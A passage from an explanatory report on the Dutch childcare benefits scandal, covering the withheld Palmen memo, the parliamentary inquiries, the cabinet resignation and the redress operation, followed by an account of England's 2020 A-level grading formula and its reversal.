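The Ombudsman's investigation was also easier to dismiss because it covered only one group of 232 families. Officials told Menno Snel, who became junior finance minister in October 2017, that the problems had been dealt with, and he did not ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The Ombudsman had criticised how the authority treated the parents, but the ministry still believed the authority had good reason to suspect them. As late as March 2019, according to PwC, Snel assumed there had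 been signs of fraud by both the agency and the parents.

The Ombudsman had pointed out that the law required officials to give parents a second chance to supply documents. The authority at first did this only in certain types of check, including fraud investigations, and extended the practice in 2020 after press coverage and further questions from the Ombudsman.

Within weeks of the report, Omtzigt asked whether abruptly stopping benefits had caused parents unnecessary and significant harm. Wiebes answered on 15 September 2017 that there was "no evidence of that". At the inquiry three years later, he called this answer wrong and idiotic. Six months before his answer, the benefits department had received Palmen's advice to compensate the parents, but nobody had told him about it.

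### MPs and reporters reopen the case

Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, became the best-known critics of the tax authority in parliament. Ministers had to answer MPs' questions, but their answers depended on what officials gave them. In autumn 2018 the tax authority's own auditors checked whether parliament had received all the relevant CAF 11 documents. They searched only the names of files and folders, not their contents, and missed Palmen's memo.

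In March 2019, under growing pressure from parliament and the press, Snel asked the government's audit service to examine other CAF cases. On 24 April the Council of State overturned another decision to stop a family's benefit. Officials later told PwC that this ruling was the start of a change in their thinking.

Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws were also asking the tax authority about the case. Their questions led it to examine whether it had ever had good grounds to suspect the CAF 11 parents. On 4 June a team leader reported that the original investigation, which had begun with reports from municipal health inspectors, did not meet the standards of the authority's audit handbook. The records were scattered and incomplete, and did not justify how the authority had treated the parents.

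The court and the Ombudsman had established that the authority treated suspects unfairly. The reporters' main contribution was to show that it had also lacked a sound basis for suspecting them. Ministry staff told PwC that the finding caused something like a crisis. Snel wrote to parliament on 11 June about finding a solution for the CAF 11 parents, and met some of them the same day. Instead of paying them immediately, he asked a committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, to advise on compensation.

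Snel also learned that summer that the authority was still forcibly collecting debts from parents in other CAF cases, and agreed to let it continue. The authority stopped in early November because MPs insisted. MPs also forced the disclosure of information about the "malice or gross negligence" label, which denied people an affordable repayment plan. The Socialist Party published a collection of cases in late August, and a House committee demanded an explanation in October. Snel and the ministry's top official said they were shocked by what they then learned.

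On 14 November Donner's committee reported institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. Snel resigned the following month.

### How the Council of State prolonged the harm

In a series of rulings from the early 2010s, the Council of State had upheld the all-or-nothing approach. It reasoned that a parent who had not fully met the conditions was entitled to nothing, and that the law on benefits required the authority to recover everything it had paid without entitlement. Because the judges considered both rules mandatory, they did not ask whether the result was out of proportion to the mistake.

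Parents who appealed therefore often lost, however small their mistake. The rulings also discouraged ministers from helping. One ruling led Weekers to drop his plan to reclaim only the missing contributions from the De Appelbloesem parents. When parents wrote to Asscher, he relied on the fact that the highest court had sided with the tax authority.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its earlier position and ruled that parents who had paid part of the costs were entitled to part of the benefit, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family when deciding how much to reclaim. The cabinet had begun working out a proportionate system two weeks earlier.

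Legal scholars disagree about whether the tax authority could have changed its policy without the court. Professor Marseille, a witness at the 2020 inquiry, was convinced that judges would have accepted a milder policy, such as cutting the benefit by 10% when a parent could not account for 10% of the contribution. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the inquiry, thought it possible but unlikely that the court would have changed its mind sooner. Michiel Scheltema, a former government adviser on administrative law, argued that the authority should have reconsidered first because it could see the effects on families better than a judge.

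Scheltema's argument is persuasive, since a judge sees one family's appeal and the authority had thousands of files. But the court can't blame the authority for the court's own rulings, because the parents had given the court the facts and administrative judges normally weigh whether a government decision is proportionate.

### What parliament did not learn

The House set up its inquiry committee, which included Leijten, in July 2020. The committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November and published *Unprecedented injustice* on 17 December. The report's most important finding about the government's conduct towards parliament was that MPs had repeatedly received information that was "incomplete, inaccurate, or supplied late". The committee had also received slow and sometimes incomplete answers to its own requests for documents.

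The Dutch House of Representatives committee blamed poor record-keeping, but also found that officials had supplied or withheld information to achieve a legal or political outcome. The cabinet often refused to release documents because they contained officials' "personal policy views". The committee accepted that such views sometimes deserved protection, but thought the government had applied this protection too broadly.

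Palmen's memo shows how the two causes worked together:

- **June 2019:** Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen sent her memo to a colleague. An official asked another not to circulate it or store it in the ministry's document system, and later explained that this was meant to keep the reconstruction of its history clean. A draft fact sheet for Snel mentioned the memo, but the final set did not.
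- **November 2019:** The ministry answered a freedom-of-information request from RTL Nieuws without including the memo.
- **March 2020:** The government's audit service received the memo days before publishing its report on CAF cases, and decided that it added nothing new.
- **August 2020:** The ministry asked staff for documents for the parliamentary inquiry, and Palmen sent in the memo. The official collecting them did not pass it on because it had never reached the deputy head of the tax authority or anyone more senior.
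- **October 2020:** MPs found the reference in the draft fact sheet, and Omtzigt asked for the memo. Alexandra van Huffelen, who had succeeded Snel as Staatssecretaris van Financiën, sent it with Palmen's personal policy views blacked out.
- **December 2020:** The House received the full text after a committee member had read the hidden passages aloud at a hearing.

By mid-October 2020, 24 officials had received the memo by email. PwC found no evidence that the finance minister, the two most senior officials or Snel had. But its evidence had gaps. One of the managers from 2017 refused an interview, and Snel did not let investigators look at his private phone, which he said contained no work messages. Nobody had taken minutes of the crisis meetings in June 2019.

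The officials PwC interviewed said the memo had mattered little by then, because the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report already contained the same criticism. The Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a critique of PwC's work for the House, disputes this. It argues that the memo would have made a difference to Donner's committee, which never saw it and did not describe the authority's conduct as reprehensible.

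The critics have the better argument. By 2019 the public knew that the authority had treated the parents badly, but not that the authority's own lawyer had told managers so in March 2017 and urged them to pay compensation. Parliament had asked for this kind of information. In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), Omtzigt reminded the government of a motion requiring a full account by November 2019 of who had made which decisions and on what information. *Staatssecretaris stuurt interne memo Belastingdienst naar Tweede Kamer* (2020) reports that when Van Huffelen released the lawyer's memo, she acknowledged that criticism from staff had received attention far too late.

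Ministers complained that officials had withheld information from them too, and Weekers and Wiebes spoke of a "layer of loam" through which bad news did not pass. The committee accepted this in part but found that ministers had also failed to ask probing questions. In its view, nobody had taken responsibility for the whole affair.

### The resignation and the second inquiry

Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the inquiry report. Asscher had stepped down as Labour Party leader the day before. Wiebes, by then economic affairs minister, left the government immediately, while the rest of the cabinet stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party again won the most seats in the election already scheduled for March, and in January 2022 he formed a new cabinet with the same four parties.

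In February 2021 the House voted for a broader inquiry into how the government fought fraud and served the public. The 2020 committee had only a few months and could not examine the House's own role. The new committee could examine parliament too, and held 40 public hearings in 2023. It presented its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024.

The Dutch House of Representatives committee concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind" to their unjust treatment of citizens. The cabinet and parliament had passed poor laws and failed to repair them, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts had ignored devastating results they knew about. MPs and journalists deserve much of the credit for exposing the affair, but they had also helped create the climate for it by pushing for a tough approach to fraud.

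The committee recommended testing laws against the constitution, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and abolishing the benefits system. It also wanted to take the administrative court out of the Council of State, which both advises the government on bills and judges disputes under the resulting laws. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 within a short time, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings*. The committee warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that "it could happen again tomorrow".

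### What the resignation achieved

The argument that the resignation achieved little rests mainly on its timing. The cabinet had ended the all-or-nothing approach more than a year earlier and had already apologised and begun to compensate parents. It resigned two months before an election, stayed on as a caretaker and then returned under the same prime minister. The resignation had no direct consequences for the officials involved, and the ministry told staff that it would not use PwC's findings in disciplinary proceedings unless they showed intent or suspected crimes.

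It also did not solve the problem of missing information. Officials have since found tens of millions of documents about the affair in a tax authority data vault, according to ANP's *Palmen*. Trouw reported on an internal memo that described a "working agreement" not to share certain documents about the parents. The memo's writers considered this agreement unlawful. The responsible minister denied that the government had deliberately withheld anything and called the memo an unfinished discussion paper, according to ANP's *Palmen ontkent dat toeslagenouders stukken bewust niet kregen*. In October 2026 MPs were still asking for concrete steps to help parents faster, and the government was expected to miss its end-2027 target for financial redress, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

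The argument for the resignation is about responsibility. For years each minister had been able to point to another department, the courts or a predecessor, and Snel's departure in 2019 had not settled the matter. Because the failure was collective, it was fitting for the whole cabinet to resign, and doing so showed parents that the state accepted the blame for what had happened to them. It also showed future ministers that a scandal about benefit administration could end a government. The House approved the second inquiry less than a month later, although the 2020 report might well have led to that anyway.

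The resignation therefore mattered more as an admission than as a remedy. The practical changes for parents came from earlier pressure by the courts, MPs and the press, and did not depend on who was in government.

Sandra Palmen, the minister who denied that the government had withheld documents, had joined the cabinet to take charge of redress for the parents. When her party left the government in 2025, the remaining parties asked her to stay because many victims trusted her, and she kept the post under the next prime minister, Rob Jetten, according to ANP's *Palmen (ex-NSC) blijft als staatssecretaris Herstel Toeslagen*.

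## Dutch redress since 2020 and what changed in practice

In December 2020, days after the parliamentary inquiry reported, the Dutch cabinet promised at least €30,000 to every parent harmed by the childcare benefits affair. Nearly 70,000 people applied. By the end of 2025 the government had told almost all of them whether it recognised them as victims, but most of those who had claimed for larger losses, such as a home or a career, were still waiting.

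### From application to payment

The process has four steps, as Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, reported to parliament:

1. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. Public creditors then stopped collecting their older debts.
2. A new recovery agency ran a first test, a quick check of whether the tax authority had wronged the applicant. Parents who passed received €30,000.
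3. In a full assessment, a case handler went through the records year by year, asked for the parent's own account and calculated the loss. Parents whose loss exceeded €30,000 received the difference. About 14,740 people who had failed the first test passed at this stage.
4. Parents whose losses went further, such as those who had lost a home, a job or their health, could claim for additional damage.

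The full assessment adds 25% of the lost benefit for financial damage and, for distress, €500 for every half-year between the first bad news and the decision. Suppose the mother in the earlier example, who lost €13,500 over a missing €300, got her bill at the start of 2014 and her decision at the start of 2024. Her total would be 13,500 + 3,375 + 10,000 = €26,875 before interest and legal costs, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum. A parent who had lost €500 would receive the same. About 61% of recognised parents got no more than the minimum, and the average was €40,400.

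Recognition also brought debt relief, so that compensation would not go straight to creditors. By the end of 2025, public bodies had cancelled €1.06 billion of debts from before 2021, and the government had paid off €216 million of private arrears. Loans from friends or relatives generally qualified only with a court judgment or a notary's deed.

Children of recognised parents receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age in July 2023, and former partners who meet the criteria receive €10,000. These payments are gestures of support and do not depend on how much the family lost. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that three children could claim damages from the state in their own right, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Staat aansprakelijk tegenover kinderen van toeslagenmoeder*. Their mother had already received €197,092. The court treated the family as exceptional,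 so other children would have to prove their own cases.

Families whose children went into care have fared worse. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reports more than 3,500 such children since 2005, over twice the figure given in 2024, and estimates that only 5% have returned home. Parents had hoped that a state commission would re-examine each removal. In September 2026 they learned that it would give only a general verdict for now.

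Municipalities also help with housing, work, health, family problems and money. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps and time limits for this help, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

### Where cases wait

| | Received | Finished | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for recognition | 69,577 | 69,218 | December 2025 |
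| Objections to decisions | 19,903 | 11,200 | December 2025 |
| Claims for additional damage | about 19,000 | about 3,300 | March 2026 |
| Payments to children | 122,715 | 115,368 | December 2025 |
| Applications from former partners | 8,434 | 7,091 | December 2025 |

The agency handles objections slowly because it cannot find enough senior lawyers. It tried using a team from an outside firm, but computer problems and difficulties handing over files cancelled out any gain in speed.

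Parents can formally notify the agency that a decision is late, collect a penalty payment and then go to court, where a judge can order the agency to decide by a certain date but cannot give it the staff to do so. By the end of 2025 the agency had paid €59 million in penalties, and judges had upheld about 18,700 complaints about late decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen, as State Secretary for Finance, admitted to parliament that the damage system could not cope with the numbers and had therefore not complied with the law.

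The longest queue was for additional damage. A committee worked out each parent's actual loss and could handle about 900 cases a year, while about 9,000 parents were waiting, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026). At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken about ten years. In January 2025 a committee led by Chris van Dam, a former MP, warned that full recovery could take 15 to 20 years and called the operation an "unclear and unworkable tangle", according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). Van Dam also thought the government should stop promising to restore victims' lives, because it could not do so.

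On his advice, the government reduced the many routes to two main ones. Both offer fixed amounts for each kind of loss instead of an exact calculation. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which helps them identify their losses, or enter their losses on a website, MijnHerstel. Parents who reject the fixed offer can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show that the affair caused their losses, and they cannot return to the fixed offer if the result is lower.

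The new routes have fallen far short of the plans. SGH was supposed to reach 14,000 settlements in 2025 and reached just over 1,300. About 75 parents had signed a settlement through the MijnHerstel website by July 2026, seven months after it opened. MijnHerstel can produce an offer within a month, compared with about three months at SGH, but four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Parents who want someone to listen to what happened to them may not see a web form as a substitute.

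The cabinet wants to have compensated all parents by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Palmen told parliament that SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675. At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years, excluding new ones. The target may also have become easier. In July the goal was to compensate everyone financially, but Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* describes the September goal as making everyone an offer. Dagblad010 reports that Inge van Dijk, one of the MPs pressing for faster redress, suggested sorting parents into categories so that some could get help sooner.

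### What it costs

The budget for 2020 to 2028 is €11.3 billion, of which about €7 billion was for the years up to 2025. The total was €11.6 billion a few months earlier, but the ministry did not manage to spend the difference in 2025 and expects to need it later.

Awards from the first test and full assessment come to about €1.8 billion, a quarter of the budget up to 2025. The rest includes debt relief, payments to children and former partners, damage settlements, help from municipalities and running costs. The recovery agency alone had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

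### The 20,000 disputed victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents, nearly half of those it had recognised as victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

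The dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because, according to the tax authority, they had not answered its letters. The recovery agency treated a parent as a victim of bias if the authority had stopped the benefit without giving the parent a chance to respond. To reject such a claim, officials needed a copy of the letter, but their systems held copies only from 2017 onwards. Officials accepted a parent's account that no letter had arrived if they found no copy. This shifted the burden of proof to the state, after the tax authority had made parents prove their innocence.

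Staatssecretaris van Financiën traces this policy to the CAF fraud investigations, in which officials handled files by hand and kept no central record of letters. Policymakers assumed that records of automated mailings were just as incomplete, but the benefits department had a log of those mailings and was still using it. The government's audit service examined the log and confirmed in early 2026 that it was reliable.

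NRC's sources and the ministry disagree about who knew of the log. The sources said that officials had warned of the problem from the start, and that successive junior ministers knew about the log and blocked its use. The ministry said that before 2024 staff had called so many missing letters implausible, and had once mentioned records from a particular period, but that the first concrete tip about the log came in the summer of 2024.

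The ministry at first did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. In July, the State Secretary for Finance called the account "incorrect and incomplete" for several reasons. The log records that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Some parents had handed in documents at a counter, where staff did not always process them properly. Assessors who recognised a parent because a letter was missing also did not look for other forms of bias, so the parent might still have been a victim. Only a new assessment of every case could establish the number, and Palmen refused to order one because it would frighten parents and delay the rest of the operation. Parents can keep the money unless they knowingly claimed it without being entitled to it.

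These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 20,000. But if nobody can know the number without new assessments, the ministry cannot show that NRC's figure is wrong either. The ministry also does not explain in its reply why officials left the log unused for years. Checking the log would have required nothing from parents, and the agency could still have believed parents who gave a credible account of a lost reply.

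If NRC's figure is right, the wrong payments cost at least €600 million, about 5% of the budget. The total cost would be higher, because recognition also led to debt relief and payments to children.

### Speed, generosity and accuracy

In 2020 the government had a strong argument for paying parents before checking their claims in detail. Some had been in trouble for ten years, and asking them for more paperwork would have repeated what the tax authority had done to them. A flat payment was quick, and overpaying some people was better than rejecting real victims again.

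The generous compensation later slowed redress. The government had at first expected several thousand victims, but the €30,000 minimum gave people a reason to apply even if their loss was small or uncertain. Most applicants received a full assessment of every year, and those assessments took until the end of 2025. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC found that wrongly recognising so many parents had delayed help for real victims. That is plausible, although nobody has published how many of the disputed parents also claimed for additional damage.

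The government has since reintroduced closer checks at a later stage, when parents claim for additional damage. Parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years no longer get the benefit of the doubt, unless the authority stopped their benefit while they were using childcare, the authority took at least a year to restore it, or they were living at or below the subsistence level. The government could have drawn a similar line in 2020, paid modest fixed amounts for small losses without a full assessment, and assigned its case handlers and lawyers to the families who had lost homes and jobs.

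### A faster correction for students

DUO, the student grants agency, used the risk formula described earlier to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The formula gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but it disproportionately selected students with a migration background.

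Reporters revealed the pattern in June 2023, and the education minister stopped the use of the formula within days. He apologised in March 2024, after an investigation found indirect discrimination. In November 2024, 17 months after the first reports, the government announced refunds for over 10,000 students, according to headlines on NL Times' *benefits scandal* page. In the childcare affair, 40 months passed between the Ombudsman's report of August 2017 and the promise of €30,000.

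The refunds were simpler because DUO knew from its own files how much it had taken from each student and did not need to measure distress or trace the loss of a house. Ministers had also just seen the damage denial had done to their predecessors. The government had become much quicker to admit a wrong and repay people, but it still relied on reporters to discover the discrimination, about 11 years after the checks began in 2012.

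### The register and the regulators

In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. No law required them to list anything when it opened. Reporters and researchers can use the register to find out what to ask about. An entry for the childcare risk model might have shown that the model used nationality, but not how often officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

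The data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023 and can impose fines. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality. Such a fine moves public money from one part of the state to another, so it mainly affects reputations. Palmen reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, had decided 31 cases from benefit recipients by the end of 2025. It found indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. These rulings give individual parents official acknowledgement, but years after the harm.

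Agencies have also changed some of their practices. The government announced milder penalties for benefit mistakes in July 2025, and the police dropped an algorithm for predicting crime in February 2026, according to NL Times headlines. Since June 2026 the benefits agency has been introducing notices that show how it calculated a provisional award, which makes it easier for parents to spot a mistake before it becomes a debt. But NL Times reported in January 2026 that the government still refused to tell some parents why it had labelled them fraudsters.

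The government has not followed the recommendation of parliament's second inquiry to abolish the benefits system, so a parent whose income rises during the year can still end up owing money.

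## The 2020 exam grades in England, reversed in four days

Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16 and A-levels at about 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university places depend on them. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. That September, the exams regulator, Ofqual (2020), told MPs in a written statement that it had advised him to hold the exams with pupils spaced apart and had set out the risks of the alternatives.

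Williamson instead directed Ofqual to arrange calculated grades, with a national pattern similar to earlier years. Ofqual could have refused, but decided that pupils needed grades to move on to college, university or work. When results came out on 13 August, its formula had set about 281,000 A-level grades lower than teachers had proposed. Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August.

### Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades

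In June, schools sent the exam boards two judgements about each pupil in each subject: the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the pupil's rank among classmates with the same proposed grade, with no ties allowed. Ofqual explains its reasoning and formula in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages.

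Earlier research had found that teachers predicted the right grade about half the time, too high a grade a third of the time and too low a grade the rest. They ranked pupils more reliably, because comparing two pupils is easier than comparing one with an abstract standard. In 2020 their grades would have raised the share of A-levels at A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7%. The year before, that share had changed by one percentage point. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That is a defensible way to judge one pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so the national results came out too high.

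Ofqual was also worried about fairness between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a pupil with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to an equally good pupil with a generous one. The teaching unions backed the plan to adjust teachers' grades statistically, and 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with the plan's aims.

### How the formula worked

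For each subject in each school, Ofqual and the exam boards worked out how many of each grade to award, and then handed them out in order of rank:

1. They took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject in the previous three years, or up to two years for GCSEs.
2. They adjusted for changes in pupils' ability, measured by earlier results. For A-levels this meant average GCSE grades, and for GCSEs it meant the tests that children take at the end of primary school. Ofqual sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by earlier results and calculated what share of each band had reached each A-level grade. In its example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth band.
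3. They reduced the adjustment if many pupils had no earlier results on record.
4. They gave the top grades to the pupils whom the school had ranked highest, and worked down the list.
5. They moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's total close to the expected one.

The first three steps amount to one formula, applied separately to each grade:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the share of this year's class that should get that grade or better.
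- *c* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got it.
- *q* is the share of this year's class who would get it if they did as well as pupils nationally with the same earlier results.
- *p* is the same national prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- *r* is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower.

The formula did not include the teacher's proposed grade, which had almost no effect on the result in classes large enough for the formula to apply in full.

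### A class of 20

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for an A-level, and none of its 60 pupils in the past three years got an A*. GCSE results are on record for 57 of those 60 and 18 of this year's 20, so *r* is 0.9. The 57 were all in the fifth band, as are 17 of the 18. The other pupil is in the top band, and her teachers propose an A* and rank her first.

With the national figures from Ofqual's example, the calculation is:

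| Grade or better | *c* | *p* | *q* | *P* | Pupils who get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% | none |
| A | 5% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 2 (ranks 1–2) |
| B | 25% | 26.3% | 30.1% | 28.4% | 4 (ranks 3–6) |
| C | 60% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 6 (ranks 7–12) |
| D | 85% | 86.8% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 5 (ranks 13–17) |
| E | 95% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 2 (ranks 18–19) |
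| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 (rank 20) |

The best pupil gets an A. The class needed a *P* of at least 2.5%, or half a pupil out of 20, to receive one A*, but her excellent GCSE results raised it only from zero to 1.8%, or 0.36 of a pupil. A larger class would not have helped her, because her share of the class and the half-pupil threshold shrink in the same proportion. Two pupils like her, or a single A* among the 60 earlier pupils, would have been enough for one A*.

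She still had a small chance of an A* in the final step, because she would be the first in her class to move up if the exam boards lowered the national A* boundary. Her own work could not affect that. The pupil ranked last would fail, even if the teacher was confident of an E, because 5% of the school's earlier pupils had failed.

Ofqual knew about this problem and estimated that it affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 A-level grades. It said it could not tell in advance which ones deserved changing, and left them to appeals.

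### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Three or four past results are a poor guide to how the next pupil will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 (*n*) and in the earlier years combined (*m*), which is 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*). Pupils got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. In between, the exam boards blended the two, with more weight on the teachers' grades in smaller classes.

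For an A-level class that stays the same size every year, the measure is 1.5 times the class size. Classes of up to three pupils therefore kept their teachers' grades, while the formula alone set the grades in classes of ten or more. Schools that had never taught the subject before also kept their teachers' grades.

The exemption made grading much more generous in some subjects than in others. Teachers' grades stood in 72% of the schools and colleges that offered Latin and 70% of those that offered German, but in only 8% of those that offered psychology. The share of A and A* grades was nearly 20 percentage points higher than Ofqual had predicted in Latin, and half a point higher in psychology.

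Private schools benefited in particular because they tend to have small classes. The table shows the share of A-level grades at A or A*:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, calculated | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 |

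The share of top grades rose by roughly a tenth of its previous level at both private schools and comprehensives. Critics nevertheless pointed to the gap between private schools and the rest. Colleges, which teach large classes, were the clearest losers because their share barely rose.

Ofqual could have kept the national total down by cutting grades in larger classes further, but that would have penalised pupils in those classes for other schools' generous grading. Its chair later told MPs that Ofqual knew the exemption favoured private schools but had found no solution. He argued that the adjusted grades still gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' unadjusted grades would have.

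### Ofqual's accuracy tests

Ofqual tested 11 methods by using earlier years' results to predict the grades of 2019, when pupils had sat real exams. It chose this one because it was among the most accurate and was easier for four exam boards to run and for schools to understand. The tests gave these results for the chosen method:

| Subject | Exactly right | Right to within one grade |
|---|---|---|
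| GCSE English language | 75% | 99% |
| A-level history | 68% | 99% |
| A-level biology | 65% | 98% |
| A-level maths | 61% | 96% |
| A-level French | 50% | 92% |
| A-level Italian | 27% | 75% |

These figures are a best case for the larger subjects. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which no teacher could have known in advance. The figures for subjects such as Italian are probably too pessimistic because the tests left out the exemption for small classes.

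Ofqual argued that the formula was about as accurate as ordinary marking, since two examiners often give the same script different grades. Exam grades are indeed uncertain, but a pupil who sits an exam can influence the grade and ask for a re-mark. Examiners' errors also affect pupils more or less at random, while the formula's errors affected predictable groups, such as the best pupils in weak schools and whole classes in improving schools.

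A result only one grade too low can also lose a pupil a university place. If the formula had a 60% chance of getting each of a pupil's three A-levels exactly right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 22% of the time (0.6³).

### Warnings before results day

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers in the spring. They never joined, because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society feared would stop them from commenting publicly on the model.

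In an interim report, the House of Commons education committee asked Ofqual to publish its method immediately. Ofqual refused, and told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that early publication would let some of them work out their results before everyone else. The concern was valid, since a school that knew the formula and its own rankings could have calculated most of its grades. But Ofqual could have had outsiders test the formula in confidence, or published it before schools submitted their rankings. Because it withheld the details until results day, pupils learned how the formula worked only when they received their grades.

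Three days before results day, the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, published a paper by Rob Cuthbert, an emeritus professor of higher education management. *A-Levels 2020* (Cuthbert, 2020) warned that most grades would depend on ranking and that the grades teachers proposed would be largely irrelevant. It also reported an estimate, based on Ofqual's own data, that 39% of teachers' grades would be lowered, and the actual figure was 39.1%.

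He also pointed out that in a single subject at a school with 20 or more entrants, the share of A and A* grades typically moved by 12 to 14 percentage points from year to year, which is two or three pupils in a class of 20. A formula based on the school's average could allow for a stronger class only if its pupils already had better GCSE results. It could not allow for better teaching or harder work after their GCSEs.

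Cuthbert was most critical of the appeals process. At first, schools could challenge only wrong data or administrative mistakes. On 6 August Ofqual also allowed appeals from schools that expected a very different pattern of grades from previous years, but individual pupils still could not appeal. Cuthbert and the analyst Dennis Sherwood had argued in July that a fair system had to let pupils challenge an unfair result even if the exam board had followed its own rules.

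England had a warning from Scotland, whose exam authority published results on 4 August after lowering about 125,000 grades, a quarter of the total. Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, at first defended the system, saying that appeals would deal with unfairness to individuals and that accepting teachers' grades would inflate results. Guy Nason, a statistics professor at Imperial College London, replied that such a method could protect the exam system and still be unfair to individuals. On 11 August the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades. England published its results two days later.

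### From 13 to 17 August

On results day, 35.6% of A-level grades in England were one step below what teachers had proposed, 3.3% were two steps below and 0.2% were three or more. Another 2.2% were higher. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% were within one grade of the teachers' proposals, and that the national results were close to those of 2019:

| Grade or better | 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
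|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

The formula worked as ministers had asked, and overall results were slightly better than the year before. But pupils compared their grades with what their teachers had expected, and a drop of one grade could lose them a university place. They protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square, chanting and carrying placards against the algorithm. The campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project prepared legal challenges with pupils, and Conservative MPs complained publicly to their own government.

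Just before results day, the government promised that schools could use mock exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and suspended them within hours.

On Monday 17 August, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. The change also covered GCSE results, due that Thursday, so most 16-year-olds never received a calculated grade they might have had to contest.

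### What forced the reversal

Taylor explained the reversal by saying that the approach had caused "real anguish and damaged public confidence", and that appeals placed a burden on teachers who were preparing to reopen schools. In September he told MPs that Ofqual had withdrawn the formula even though it was working exactly as intended. No court had ruled against it, and nobody had found a calculation error.

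It is harder to establish which pressure mattered most, because the protests, threatened lawsuits, MPs' complaints and hostile news coverage all came within the same few days. The students' protest was the most visible pressure, but ministers also faced a likely court case and a rebellion in their own party. Scotland's reversal probably mattered a great deal too, because English pupils with calculated grades would have had to compete for university places with Scottish pupils who had their teachers' grades.

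The government could also replace the formula with one announcement, because the exam boards already held a teacher's grade for every pupil. Most of the burden would fall on universities and later applicants. Pupils and schools could see the harm on the morning results came out by comparing the awarded grades with the teachers' grades.

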